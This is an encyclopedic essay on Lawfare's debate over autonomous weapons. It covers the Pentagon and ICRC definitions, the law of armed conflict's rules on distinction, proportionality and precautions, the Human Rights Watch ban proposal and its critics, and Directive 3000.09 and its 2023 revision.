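# Lawfare on Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict

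## Lawfare, autonomous weapons and the rules of war

Lawfare is a non-profit American publication on national security law and policy, published by the Lawfare Institute. Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith and Benjamin Wittes launched it as a blog on 1 September 2010. In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare* (2021), the founders recall that its first readers were a fairly small group of government lawyers, and that its first subjects were the post-2001 legal fights over Guantanamo, military commissions and drone strikes. Many early posts defended the view that the government could fight terrorist groups under wartime law, so readers tended to see the site as conservative. In the Trump years they tended to place it on the left. Its contributors are current and former officials, practising lawyers, academics, journalists and students. Under its *Editorial Guidelines*, articles should offer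 legal or policy analysis that treats opposing views fairly, and the site almost never runs opinion pieces. Articles are signed and express their authors' own views.

Lawfare's debate on autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that pick and attack targets without further human action) began in November 2012, just after the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty banning such weapons in advance. Two days after the report, the Pentagon issued its first policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09. Anderson and Waxman (2012) answered the report on 26 November in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. Kenneth Anderson is a law professor at American University, and Matthew Waxman is a law professor at Columbia who had earlier held senior posts in the State and Defense Departments. Wittes joined them on 1 December, and four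 days later the site printed a reply from a guest, Tom Malinowski, then of Human Rights Watch. Evans (2018) covered the UN talks in Geneva in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, and Lawfare returned to the talks in 2019. In *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, Emmons (2023) reported that the Pentagon had reissued its policy. In 2026 the site covered the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models.

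### Two definitions

Most American writers use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

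The other common definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In the version Evans quotes, an autonomous weapon is one with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking covers any use of force, from neutralising a target to destroying it.

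The wording of the two definitions is now nearly the same, as the ICRC (2026) also writes of weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets, but the two sides include different weapons. Mines are the clearest example. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy does not apply to them, and the Department of Defense (2012) had already excluded them from the original directive, although a mine fits the wording of the definition well enough, since nobody chooses its victim once someone has armed it.

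Homing missiles are harder to classify. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile, which switches on a seeker partway through its flight, then finds and destroys a radar unsupervised. The Pentagon classes this as a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, provided that crews use tactics that make the chosen radar likely to be the only one in the seeker's view. A system may also find, track, identify and rank possible targets and still be semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's scheme, as long as a person decides which to engage. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) instead classes a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. "Locking on" to a target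 fixed in advance does not count. A missile that searches for radar emissions after launch seems to fall between the two, and lawyers could reasonably class it either way.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 glossary, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A munition sent after a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent after any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the hardware is identical. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a law journal article published outside Lawfare, uses a broader definition, in which semi-autonomous weapons engage targets or "categories of targets" that a person selects. Under the 2023 glossary, selecting a category is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous.

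Many writers talk about "the loop" instead. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has approved. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Out of the loop means that nobody is in a position to step in. Schmitt and Thurnher match these to the Pentagon's terms "semi-autonomous", "supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous", respectively. They wrote in 2013 that the United States fielded no fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, said in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview, that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The two statements are consistent because the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous weapons. Horowitz complains in the same interview that nobody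 knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons", and delegates at the UN talks had the same trouble. Evans reports that a French brigadier, Patrick Bezombes, offered them a four-step scale in 2017 (teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous, autonomous) that puts supervised weapons below semi-autonomous ones, the reverse of the Pentagon's order.

### Autonomy, automation, AI and remote control

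Autonomy in these definitions depends on who or what selects the target, not on how advanced the machine is. A mine has no real computer, only a fuse that reacts to weight or movement, so the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, shows why "automatic" and "autonomous" are hard to keep apart. The crew sets limits such as speed and altitude, and when more missiles are coming in than people can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and shoots whatever falls within those limits. The rules are fixed and the gun does not learn. Engineers would often call this automation and reserve "autonomy" for machines that can handle situations nobody programmed them for. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the label "automatic weapons defense systems" for guns of this kind. Under the official definitions,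 the Phalanx is still an autonomous weapon, with a person on the loop, because it selects and engages targets. Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, treats autonomy as a spectrum. He puts a robot that could give itself a mission at the far end, and points out that the dispute is about a lesser step, automating the decision whether to fire.

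A remotely piloted drone such as the Predator is less autonomous than a ship's gun, though it looks more futuristic. A crew on the ground flies it, chooses the target and releases the missile. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator takes at least fifty-five people to operate. Adding an autopilot would not make it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because autonomy in navigation alone is not enough. The Taranis, a British jet designed to fly itself but wait for a person's approval before attacking, would not have qualified either.

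Loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. They are semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video feed and chooses the target. Horowitz describes an autonomous version, in which a soldier launches the munition towards an area, it turns on its seeker, and an image classifier (software trained on pictures of, say, Russian tanks) checks one object after another until something matches. Some Ukrainian drones are close to the line between the two types. When jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, they carry on to the target without their pilot. A person has still selected the target if the pilot chose it before the link was cut, but not if the drone picks it from a stored library of permitted targets.

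The classifier is artificial intelligence and is the part that worries people, but neither definition requires AI. Much military AI is also not in weapons. A decision-support system, for example, is software that suggests or ranks targets for people but does not itself release a weapon. The ICRC excludes such systems from its definition, however much their users rely on them.

### What the law asks of an attacker

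The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight, whatever the war is about. It comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, and from custom, meaning what states do because they believe the law requires it. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher note that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks reflect customary law, which binds the United States anyway. Nobody in the debate doubts that the law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons, although none of it deals with them by name apart from the treaties on mines.

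*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A person's status can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders, or whom a wound has left defenceless, is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking the weapons to help the enemy, but not if he wants them for personal gain, even though the two thefts may look exactly alike. The status of objects can change too. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a farmhouse becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as when enemy troops start firing from it.

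*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Horowitz notes that the radar targeted in his missile example might be on top of a school. The radar is still a military objective, but the attacker must weigh the harm to pupils against the value of destroying it, and the answer may be different at noon and at midnight. The law gives no formula for this comparison. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, in a passage that Wittes reproduces, asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected, so the test depends on the information available before the attack, not on the outcome.

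The duty to take *precautions* requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. With the radar on the school, that could mean checking recent images, waiting until the building is empty, using a smaller warhead, and aborting if a bus pulls up.

That last step is hard to apply to a weapon that acts hours after someone has switched it on. Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins and whether five strikes by one weapon are one attack or five. The ICRC holds that each selection and engagement of a target is a separate attack, and that every one begins at activation, since that is the last moment a person can judge it. On this view, a commander has to be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is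 active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

A *weapons review* takes place before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews when it buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A lawyer reviewing a new loitering munition would want to know how often its classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, where the army plans to use the munition, and what the warhead does to a human body.

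### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The review covers the weapon itself, while distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly concern how someone uses it. Later writers have relied on Michael Schmitt's explanation of this difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which was published in a Harvard law journal rather than on Lawfare. Schmitt, then teaching at the US Naval War College, gave the example of a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully. Biological weapons, by contrast, are unlawful in themselves, even when they hit only enemy troops.

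A weapon can be unlawful in itself because a treaty bans it by name. It may also be unlawful because it by nature causes suffering that serves no military purpose, as with bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot easily find, or because it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. For autonomous weapons, the argument is nearly always about aim. Schmitt's example is the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing Scuds at cities was plainly illegal, since they could not reliably hit the military targets there. But the missile itself was lawful, because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert.

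Schmitt applies this to autonomous weapons. He argues that even one that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier would be lawful in itself, because a commander could send it against a tank formation in remote desert or use it on the high seas far from shipping lanes. Using the same weapon on a road with mixed traffic would be illegal. The kind of illegality a critic alleges matters because a state may not use an inherently unlawful weapon anywhere, and the review ought to stop it before it reaches the troops. If only some uses are unlawful, the state may keep the weapon, and the commander who decides where to send it is responsible for using it lawfully.

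The ICRC accepts the distinction but sets a stricter test. For Schmitt and Thurnher, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if there are *no* circumstances in which someone could use it without excessive risk to civilians. The ICRC asks whether its users could comply with the law in *all* the normal or expected circumstances of its use. It adds that a system fails if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it would amount to firing blind. A munition that confuses buses with tanks passes Schmitt and Thurnher's test because an army could use it in an empty desert. Whether it passes the ICRC's test depends on where its users expect to fight.

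## Whether machines may choose human targets

Schmitt thinks even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) proposed a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" with no such exceptions. The term included weapons that fire with no human in the loop, and also weapons whose supervisor has too little time, or too many machines to watch, to make any difference. The ban was to cover development and production as well as use. Human Rights Watch thought no such weapon existed yet, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

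Human Rights Watch and Tom Malinowski, its Washington director and one of the people who reviewed the text before publication, made four claims between them:

1. Machines cannot apply distinction and proportionality.
2. Keeping a person in the loop never costs civilians any protection.
3. Nobody would answer for an unlawful killing by a machine.
4. Machines should not decide who dies, whatever the law allows.

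The claims about legal compliance and civilian protection are empirical, and better machines could prove them wrong. Accountability is partly a question of how criminal law works and partly a moral question about what victims are owed. The objection to machines deciding who dies is moral, though Malinowski linked it to an empirical argument about soldiers who refuse orders.

### Distinction and proportionality

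The main example in *Losing Humanity* is a frightened mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two armed people, and open fire. Human Rights Watch argued that such cases are typical of modern wars, in which fighters often wear no uniform and soldiers have to judge people by their conduct. Judging conduct means reading intentions, and the organisation cited a philosopher and a computer scientist who hold that a system without emotions cannot do this. That last claim is doubtful, because a machine could learn how frightened parents move without being frightened itself, and the legal test is only whether it holds its fire.

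The example for proportionality is an aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may drive into view, and the leader's military value changes as the war goes on. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed software called an "ethical governor" for such cases. It would first check an attack against a list of yes-or-no prohibitions, then run an algorithm to weigh the likely military effect against the likely harm to civilians. Arkin thought it was too early to know whether this would work. Human Rights Watch thought it could not, because the proportionality test requires a commander's judgment and good faith, which no programmer could reduce to numbers.

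Wittes was willing to assume that no robot would ever match a soldier facing the mother and her children. He asked why that should rule out a missile defence system that works better unsupervised, a robot that shoots soldiers in enemy uniform as they approach a front line, or an underwater weapon that hunts enemy submarines in wartime, when hardly any civilian submarines look like military ones. He also posted a video of a factory robot that sorts pills by colour faster and more accurately than any person, and wondered whether robots might one day sort uniformed enemies from civilians in the same way. Wittes argued that a ban on every use makes sense only if people do better than machines in every use, and that otherwise it would lock in a level of human error that technology could have reduced.

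The other critics mostly agreed. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a longer essay for the Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman called it a mistake to start with the hardest battlefield, since many early systems would only fight other machines or operate where there are few civilians. They professed to be agnostic about what machines would eventually be able to do. Anderson was blunter on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, where he asked what made a human rights organisation an authority on the next several generations of technology.

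In *John Dehn on Autonomous Robots and Targeting*, John Dehn of the US Military Academy at West Point made a more useful distinction, between *identifying* a target and *selecting* one. If an officer programs a weapon to attack anyone in a certain uniform, the officer has selected the targets and the weapon only identifies them. Dehn doubted that the military would object to such a weapon if it was accurate enough, though the Pentagon would still class it as autonomous. Selecting a target by its behaviour is much harder. Dehn had spent years teaching soldiers to recognise hostile intent, and every example he gave them led to an endless series of "what ifs". He wrote that instructors eventually tell soldiers to use their judgment, which it may never be possible to program. He therefore accepted much of what Human Rights Watch said about the mother and her children, but still thought its proposed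 ban was too broad.

Malinowski answered in January 2013 in a guest post that Wittes (2013) published as *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*. He wrote that a robot programmed to expect enemy troops in uniform might meet children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers. Or the enemy might abandon its tanks and commandeer pickup trucks while civilians were fleeing in their own pickups. This is a good reply to Dehn, because the officer's definition was accurate when he wrote it but became false during the battle. In the same post, however, Malinowski granted that autonomous robots could use force lawfully against objects and "even, in discrete cases, against people", which meant giving up the claim that machines can never comply with the law. He now argued that nobody could write rules in advance for all the situations a robot might meet, and that a ban would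 be simpler than regulation.

The most direct recent challenge to the original claim is *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. It argues that critics overstate what the law requires. In a war between uniformed armies, much of the fighting consists of destroying equipment, and telling a tank from other objects is fairly simple. To attack people, a weapon has to match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could, which the article says machines can already do. A weapon also does not have to guess whether a soldier wants to surrender. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so it is up to him to drop his weapon and raise his hands, and some existing systems can recognise such gestures.

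The article's argument about wounded soldiers is weaker. Human Rights Watch had imagined a robot sentry that shoots an intruder once and must then work out whether he is dying, slightly hurt or pretending. The article answers that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew need not notice what an infantryman in the trench would see. That is true of helicopter crews, but a commander who sends a machine in place of the infantryman has chosen to have less information, and the duty to take precautions also applies to the choice of weapon.

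The argument about uniforms and gestures doesn't cover the mother and her children, because civilians keep their protection without signalling anything, while a soldier who wants to surrender has to make that clear. The argument works best for wars between regular armies, but Human Rights Watch took its examples from counterinsurgency. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which kind of war the writer has in mind.

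Critics also argue that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for anyone to aim lawfully. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that a reliable weapon makes predictable mistakes. A commander who knows that an anti-tank weapon sometimes attacks heavy construction vehicles can keep it away from building sites, or may lawfully accept the risk if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. This argument is convincing for a missile that homes in on radar emissions, because engineers can list most of the things that emit similar signals. It is less convincing for software trained on pictures, which can confuse objects that no person would think alike. If users cannot foresee such errors, the weapon fails the ICRC's test, however accurate it is on average.

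### A person in the loop

Malinowski's argument for remote control holds even if machines perform well. Wittes (2012) published it with a rejoinder on 6 December, in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Malinowski agreed that robots have real advantages for civilians. They do not kill out of anger, panic or fatigue, they can go closer to a target because they have no fear of dying, and they process information quickly. But he argued that a remotely controlled weapon has the same advantages, and a person still decides whether to fire. Wittes's submarine hunter could find its target by itself and then wait for someone to approve the torpedo. Removing that person might help an army fight faster, but Malinowski could not see how it would protect civilians.

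Malinowski made one exception, writing that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning systems that fire at unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. Wittes welcomed this but said it would surprise anyone who had read *Losing Humanity*. The text gives some support to both of them. It calls missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome "automatic", says that they technically fall short of full autonomy, and asks only for further study of them. But the proposed ban extends to weapons whose operator may not have enough time to override the computer, and *Losing Humanity* elsewhere describes the operators of missile defences as having half a second to object. Read literally, the recommendation could easily cover these systems.

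Wittes imagined two weapons for attacks on people. One is a small, quiet robot that hovers for a long time over the compound of a terrorist leader whom people have already chosen as the target. The leader keeps his wives and children close to him to deter drone strikes. The robot, which carries a very small charge, waits until he is far enough from everyone else and then strikes within a fraction of a second. The other is a Hellfire missile that crashes harmlessly into the ground if it calculates in flight that the risk of civilian casualties is higher than the people who launched it were willing to accept.

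The Hellfire is a poor counterexample. A person has already approved the attack and the machine can only call it off, so civilians have two checks instead of one. It is hard to see why a supporter of the ban would object to that. For people near the target, deciding to fire is very different from deciding not to fire, though Wittes says the two are really the same thing.

The hovering robot is a better example. If the safe moment lasts half a second, an operator who has to approve the shot will either miss it or fire too late, when a child may have walked back into range. Malinowski could reply that the operator should then not fire. That protects the family today, but the army may come back tomorrow with a larger bomb. One plausible case is enough to refute the claim that keeping a person in the loop never leaves civilians worse off, though it doesn't show that such cases are common. In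 January, Malinowski did not contest this case on grounds of civilian protection. Anderson and Waxman point out in their Hoover essay that an enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon, and that the link may be too slow in fast combat, but in those situations autonomy mostly helps the army that uses it.

Malinowski's proposal also has a difficulty that neither man addressed. *Losing Humanity* itself warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine even when there is evidence that it is wrong. In Malinowski's scheme, the robot identifies the target and calculates the likely effects before the person decides, and a tired operator may simply agree with it.

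### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Human Rights Watch considered who could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's war crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. This would cover a commander who recklessly sent out a dangerous robot, but not one who had no reason to expect the crime, could not reprogram the machine once it was in the field, and had no way to punish it. A programmer would be responsible only if he caused the unlawful act on purpose. Weapons makers are seldom liable for how armies use their products, especially if they have disclosed the risks, and poor, displaced victims are unlikely to sue a company in a foreign court. Punishing the robot would neither deter other robots nor satisfy anybody. Human Rights Watch concluded that the law would no longer deter such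 acts or give victims some retribution.

Anderson and Waxman replied that individual criminal liability is important but only one of many ways to enforce the law of armed conflict. Their post does not list the others, but weapons reviews are an obvious example, since they can stop a bad weapon before it kills anyone. Their reply is a fair answer on deterrence, but a review does little for a family that wants to see someone punished.

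The gap is also narrower than it looks, because much of it already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who shoots the children with toy guns after an honest and reasonable mistake will normally not go to prison, and nor will his commander. The same law would apply to anyone who deliberately sent a robot to kill civilians and, as Human Rights Watch accepted, to a commander who deployed one recklessly. The remaining gap covers acts that would clearly be crimes if a soldier had committed them, such as repeatedly firing at people who have surrendered, but that nobody intended or could have foreseen. How often these would happen depends on how predictable the weapons are.

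Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that robots might be unacceptable because no adequate system of legal accountability can exist for them. Human Rights Watch (2020) still warned that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability.

### Soldiers who refuse

In his first contribution, which Anderson and Waxman (2012) published in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Malinowski argued that the capacity to refuse orders is perhaps the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers. Even the worst dictators have to consider that their troops may rebel or quietly disobey. Robots would give a Qaddafi or an Assad an army that never refused, and he could program it to hunt down protest leaders or fire on crowds.

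Anderson and Waxman answered with the Syrian war, then under way. They did not think that the consciences of Assad's commanders would determine whether he used his chemical weapons, or that he needed sophisticated robots to wipe out civilians. Neither side gave evidence of how often troops refuse orders. But Malinowski's argument does not depend on refusal being common, since a ruler who merely fears a mutiny has some reason to hold back. The argument applies mainly to governments that turn weapons on their own people, and is much less relevant to which weapons a generally law-abiding army should be free to use against a foreign enemy.

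*Losing Humanity* also gives an example from ordinary combat, in which a child points a gun at a soldier, who may lawfully shoot. The soldier might think of his own children, hold fire and try to capture the child or advance another way, but a robot would not. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers also feel fear and rage, which lead them to kill people they should have spared. Human Rights Watch admitted that this had some merit but still regarded emotion as one of the best safeguards civilians have. That claim depends on how the good and bad effects of emotion balance out across many soldiers and wars, and *Losing Humanity* offers no figures on this.

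Critics also worried that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send machines in place of their own troops. Anderson and Waxman objected that withholding the machines for this reason treats soldiers and civilians as hostages, denying them a more humane way of fighting so that politicians will hesitate. They added that the same worry would apply to existing weapons that strike from a distance. Critics who accept cruise missiles would find that second point hard to answer.

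### If machines outperformed soldiers

Wittes ended his December rejoinder by asking whether the real goal was to keep people in the loop even if robots could follow the law better without them. In January Malinowski came close to saying yes. He granted that the hovering robot might reach the same legal conclusion as a military lawyer. But proportionality means weighing the value of a human life, and he asked how we would feel on learning that a computer had judged the death of someone we loved to be proportionate. A month later Wittes mocked a Human Rights Watch petition against "killer robots", which reused the example of the child with the toy gun. Malinowski replied, in a post by Wittes (2013), *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, that the petition's wording was over-simplified but its bottom line was right, and that a person should always be in the loop for lethal decisions.

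If machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, the arguments from distinction and civilian protection would count against a ban. The accountability argument would be weaker because there would be fewer unlawful deaths, but it would still apply because nobody would be accountable for some of them. The worry about dictators would be just as strong, since a robot that is better at telling people apart is also better at finding a particular protest leader.

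In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) try to build a moral case against letting machines choose human targets that would hold even if autonomous weapons followed the law as well as people do, or better. They are not satisfied with the usual claim that death by algorithm violates human dignity, because if programmers build a machine to make only lawful attacks, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires at coordinates sent by a distant command centre. They are more sympathetic to arguments from compassion, but accept that these have to account for soldiers' anger and cruelty.

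Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on the fact that the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". What matters to Shany and Shereshevsky is that Orwell could choose, for whatever reason or for none that he could explain. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, systematically uses all the force the law allows. A programmer could presumably add a rule to spare men in that state, but the result would again be fixed in advance, and the man's life would depend on whether someone had anticipated his situation.

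Malinowski had in mind soldiers who refuse to carry out a massacre, which the law already forbids, whereas Orwell declined to do something lawful. Machines that comply better with the law still cannot replace what he did, so this argument is much harder to refute with better technology. But suppose that machines would kill ten civilians in a campaign and soldiers would kill fifteen. Keeping the soldiers would mean five more civilian deaths, and the people spared would mostly be enemy combatants whom somebody happened to pity. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise the tension, since they describe the law of armed conflict as a pragmatic body of rules meant to reduce suffering.

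Keeping a human choice may sacrifice less accuracy than the example suggests, because they would accept a person on the loop, who lets the machine aim but can still stop it. Where there is time for a veto, an army could have most of the machine's accuracy and still leave a person the choice Orwell had. In Wittes's compound example, the safe moment passes in half a second, so the army would have to give up either the accuracy or the choice.

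## How much human judgment or control is enough

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also allows weapons that select and engage targets on their own, so it does not guarantee that a person will decide whether to fire on each target. The judgment can come before launch, when a commander decides what kind of target the weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

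### What the directive requires

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, which follows the preliminary design, and again before it is fielded, or given to troops for operations. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

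At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment when the weapon is used as the military plans, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. By the second review, its developers need results from tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. They must also show that operators can understand the controls and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review before the first approval and a full one before the second.

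Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them.

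A Phalanx gun that defends its own ship against missiles fits the second exemption. No exemption covers a weapon that selects people as targets, even if someone supervises it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". This removes the senior officials' check on whether a weapon meets the judgment standard, probably when commanders are most impatient to have the weapon. The standard itself still applies, as does the separate duty to carry out a legal review.

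### Neither a ban nor a person in the loop

In 2012 Malinowski read the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons as a ban, and Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, corrected this reading in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Lawfare, 2023). She explained that the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon, and only sets out which ones need extra review. Every Defense Department directive has a ten-year lifespan, which some observers had mistaken in this case for a pause in development.

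Many people inside the Pentagon also mistakenly believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, a former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks. Kahn writes that some leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic obstacle. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who reportedly said that year that none had been required to, though officials who think a review amounts to a ban have little reason to request one.

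Kahn slightly overstates the point in writing that the original policy placed no restrictions on development or use. A weapon that needs senior approval cannot go ahead without it, which is a restriction even if no type of weapon is banned.

Pentagon officials still say the directive keeps a person in the loop. One said in 2026, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The directive doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop", and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that attack without further input from an operator. The official's statement is true of semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator has to select their targets. The official may also have meant that a person is always responsible for what a weapon does, but a soldier can be responsible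 for a weapon he switched on without approving each of its attacks.

### The 2023 rewrite

Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that one aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to read it the same way. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, reviewed the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He found the judgment standard unchanged, and joked that nobody should worry about bots controlling bots because "human operator" had become "operator".

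The new text refers directly to AI, which the old one did not, and applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI to weapons. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit a weapon's technology. That could be hard with neural networks, whose workings are often opaque even to their designers.

A weapon now clearly needs senior review if an upgrade makes it autonomous, however long it has been in service. A remotely piloted drone, for example, would need review if new software let it choose its own targets. A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially.

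The rewrite also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and other offices. It advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs review and supports the officials who decide. Scharre writes that under the old text it was unclear where to ask. The people who buy weapons must now also record why they think a particular weapon is exempt.

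Other changes made the rules looser. An exempt defensive weapon previously had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could shut it down by hand. It can now defend them from elsewhere through a network, or sit on an uncrewed ship. Any one of the senior officials who previously had to request a waiver together can now request it alone. Tests now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended, rather than "ensure" that they do.

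Kahn called the revised directive a clear and comprehensive framework and an important step forward, but Human Rights Watch considered it inadequate. It objected that nobody had specified what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides, that the waiver remained, and that the directive still prohibited no weapon. It also noted that the policy does not cover the CIA or the police.

Kahn is right that the process is easier to follow, because a program manager can now find out whether a weapon needs review and where to send the request. She is less convincing when she describes the governance as transparent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Without examples, outsiders cannot learn what officials have accepted as appropriate, so Human Rights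 Watch's complaint that the standard is undefined is still valid.

Another, weaker complaint from Human Rights Watch is that the new definition of "unintended engagement" covers only attacks on the wrong target and leaves out other harm to civilians. But the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", words that Human Rights Watch did not quote.

### Meaningful human control

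Human Rights Watch prefers "meaningful human control", a standard that the British group Article 36 proposed and many supporters of a treaty have adopted. Those supporters disagree about what it requires. Human Rights Watch says control includes both the judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing harm. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons.

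A commander can finish exercising judgment before a weapon takes off, whereas control suggests someone can still affect what it does. The Pentagon's standard varies with the weapon and the situation, so the appropriate level might be quite low for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, while "meaningful" sounds more like a minimum that applies everywhere.

The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" at the UN talks, and the 2023 rewrite removed several uses of it. A Pentagon official explained at a briefing that people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from judgment. That is a fair complaint, but people can also ask what "appropriate" means. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that "meaningful" is too vague and too contentious, and suggests "mindful" instead to emphasize deliberate, conscious judgment, though that also seems hard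 for a lawyer to test.

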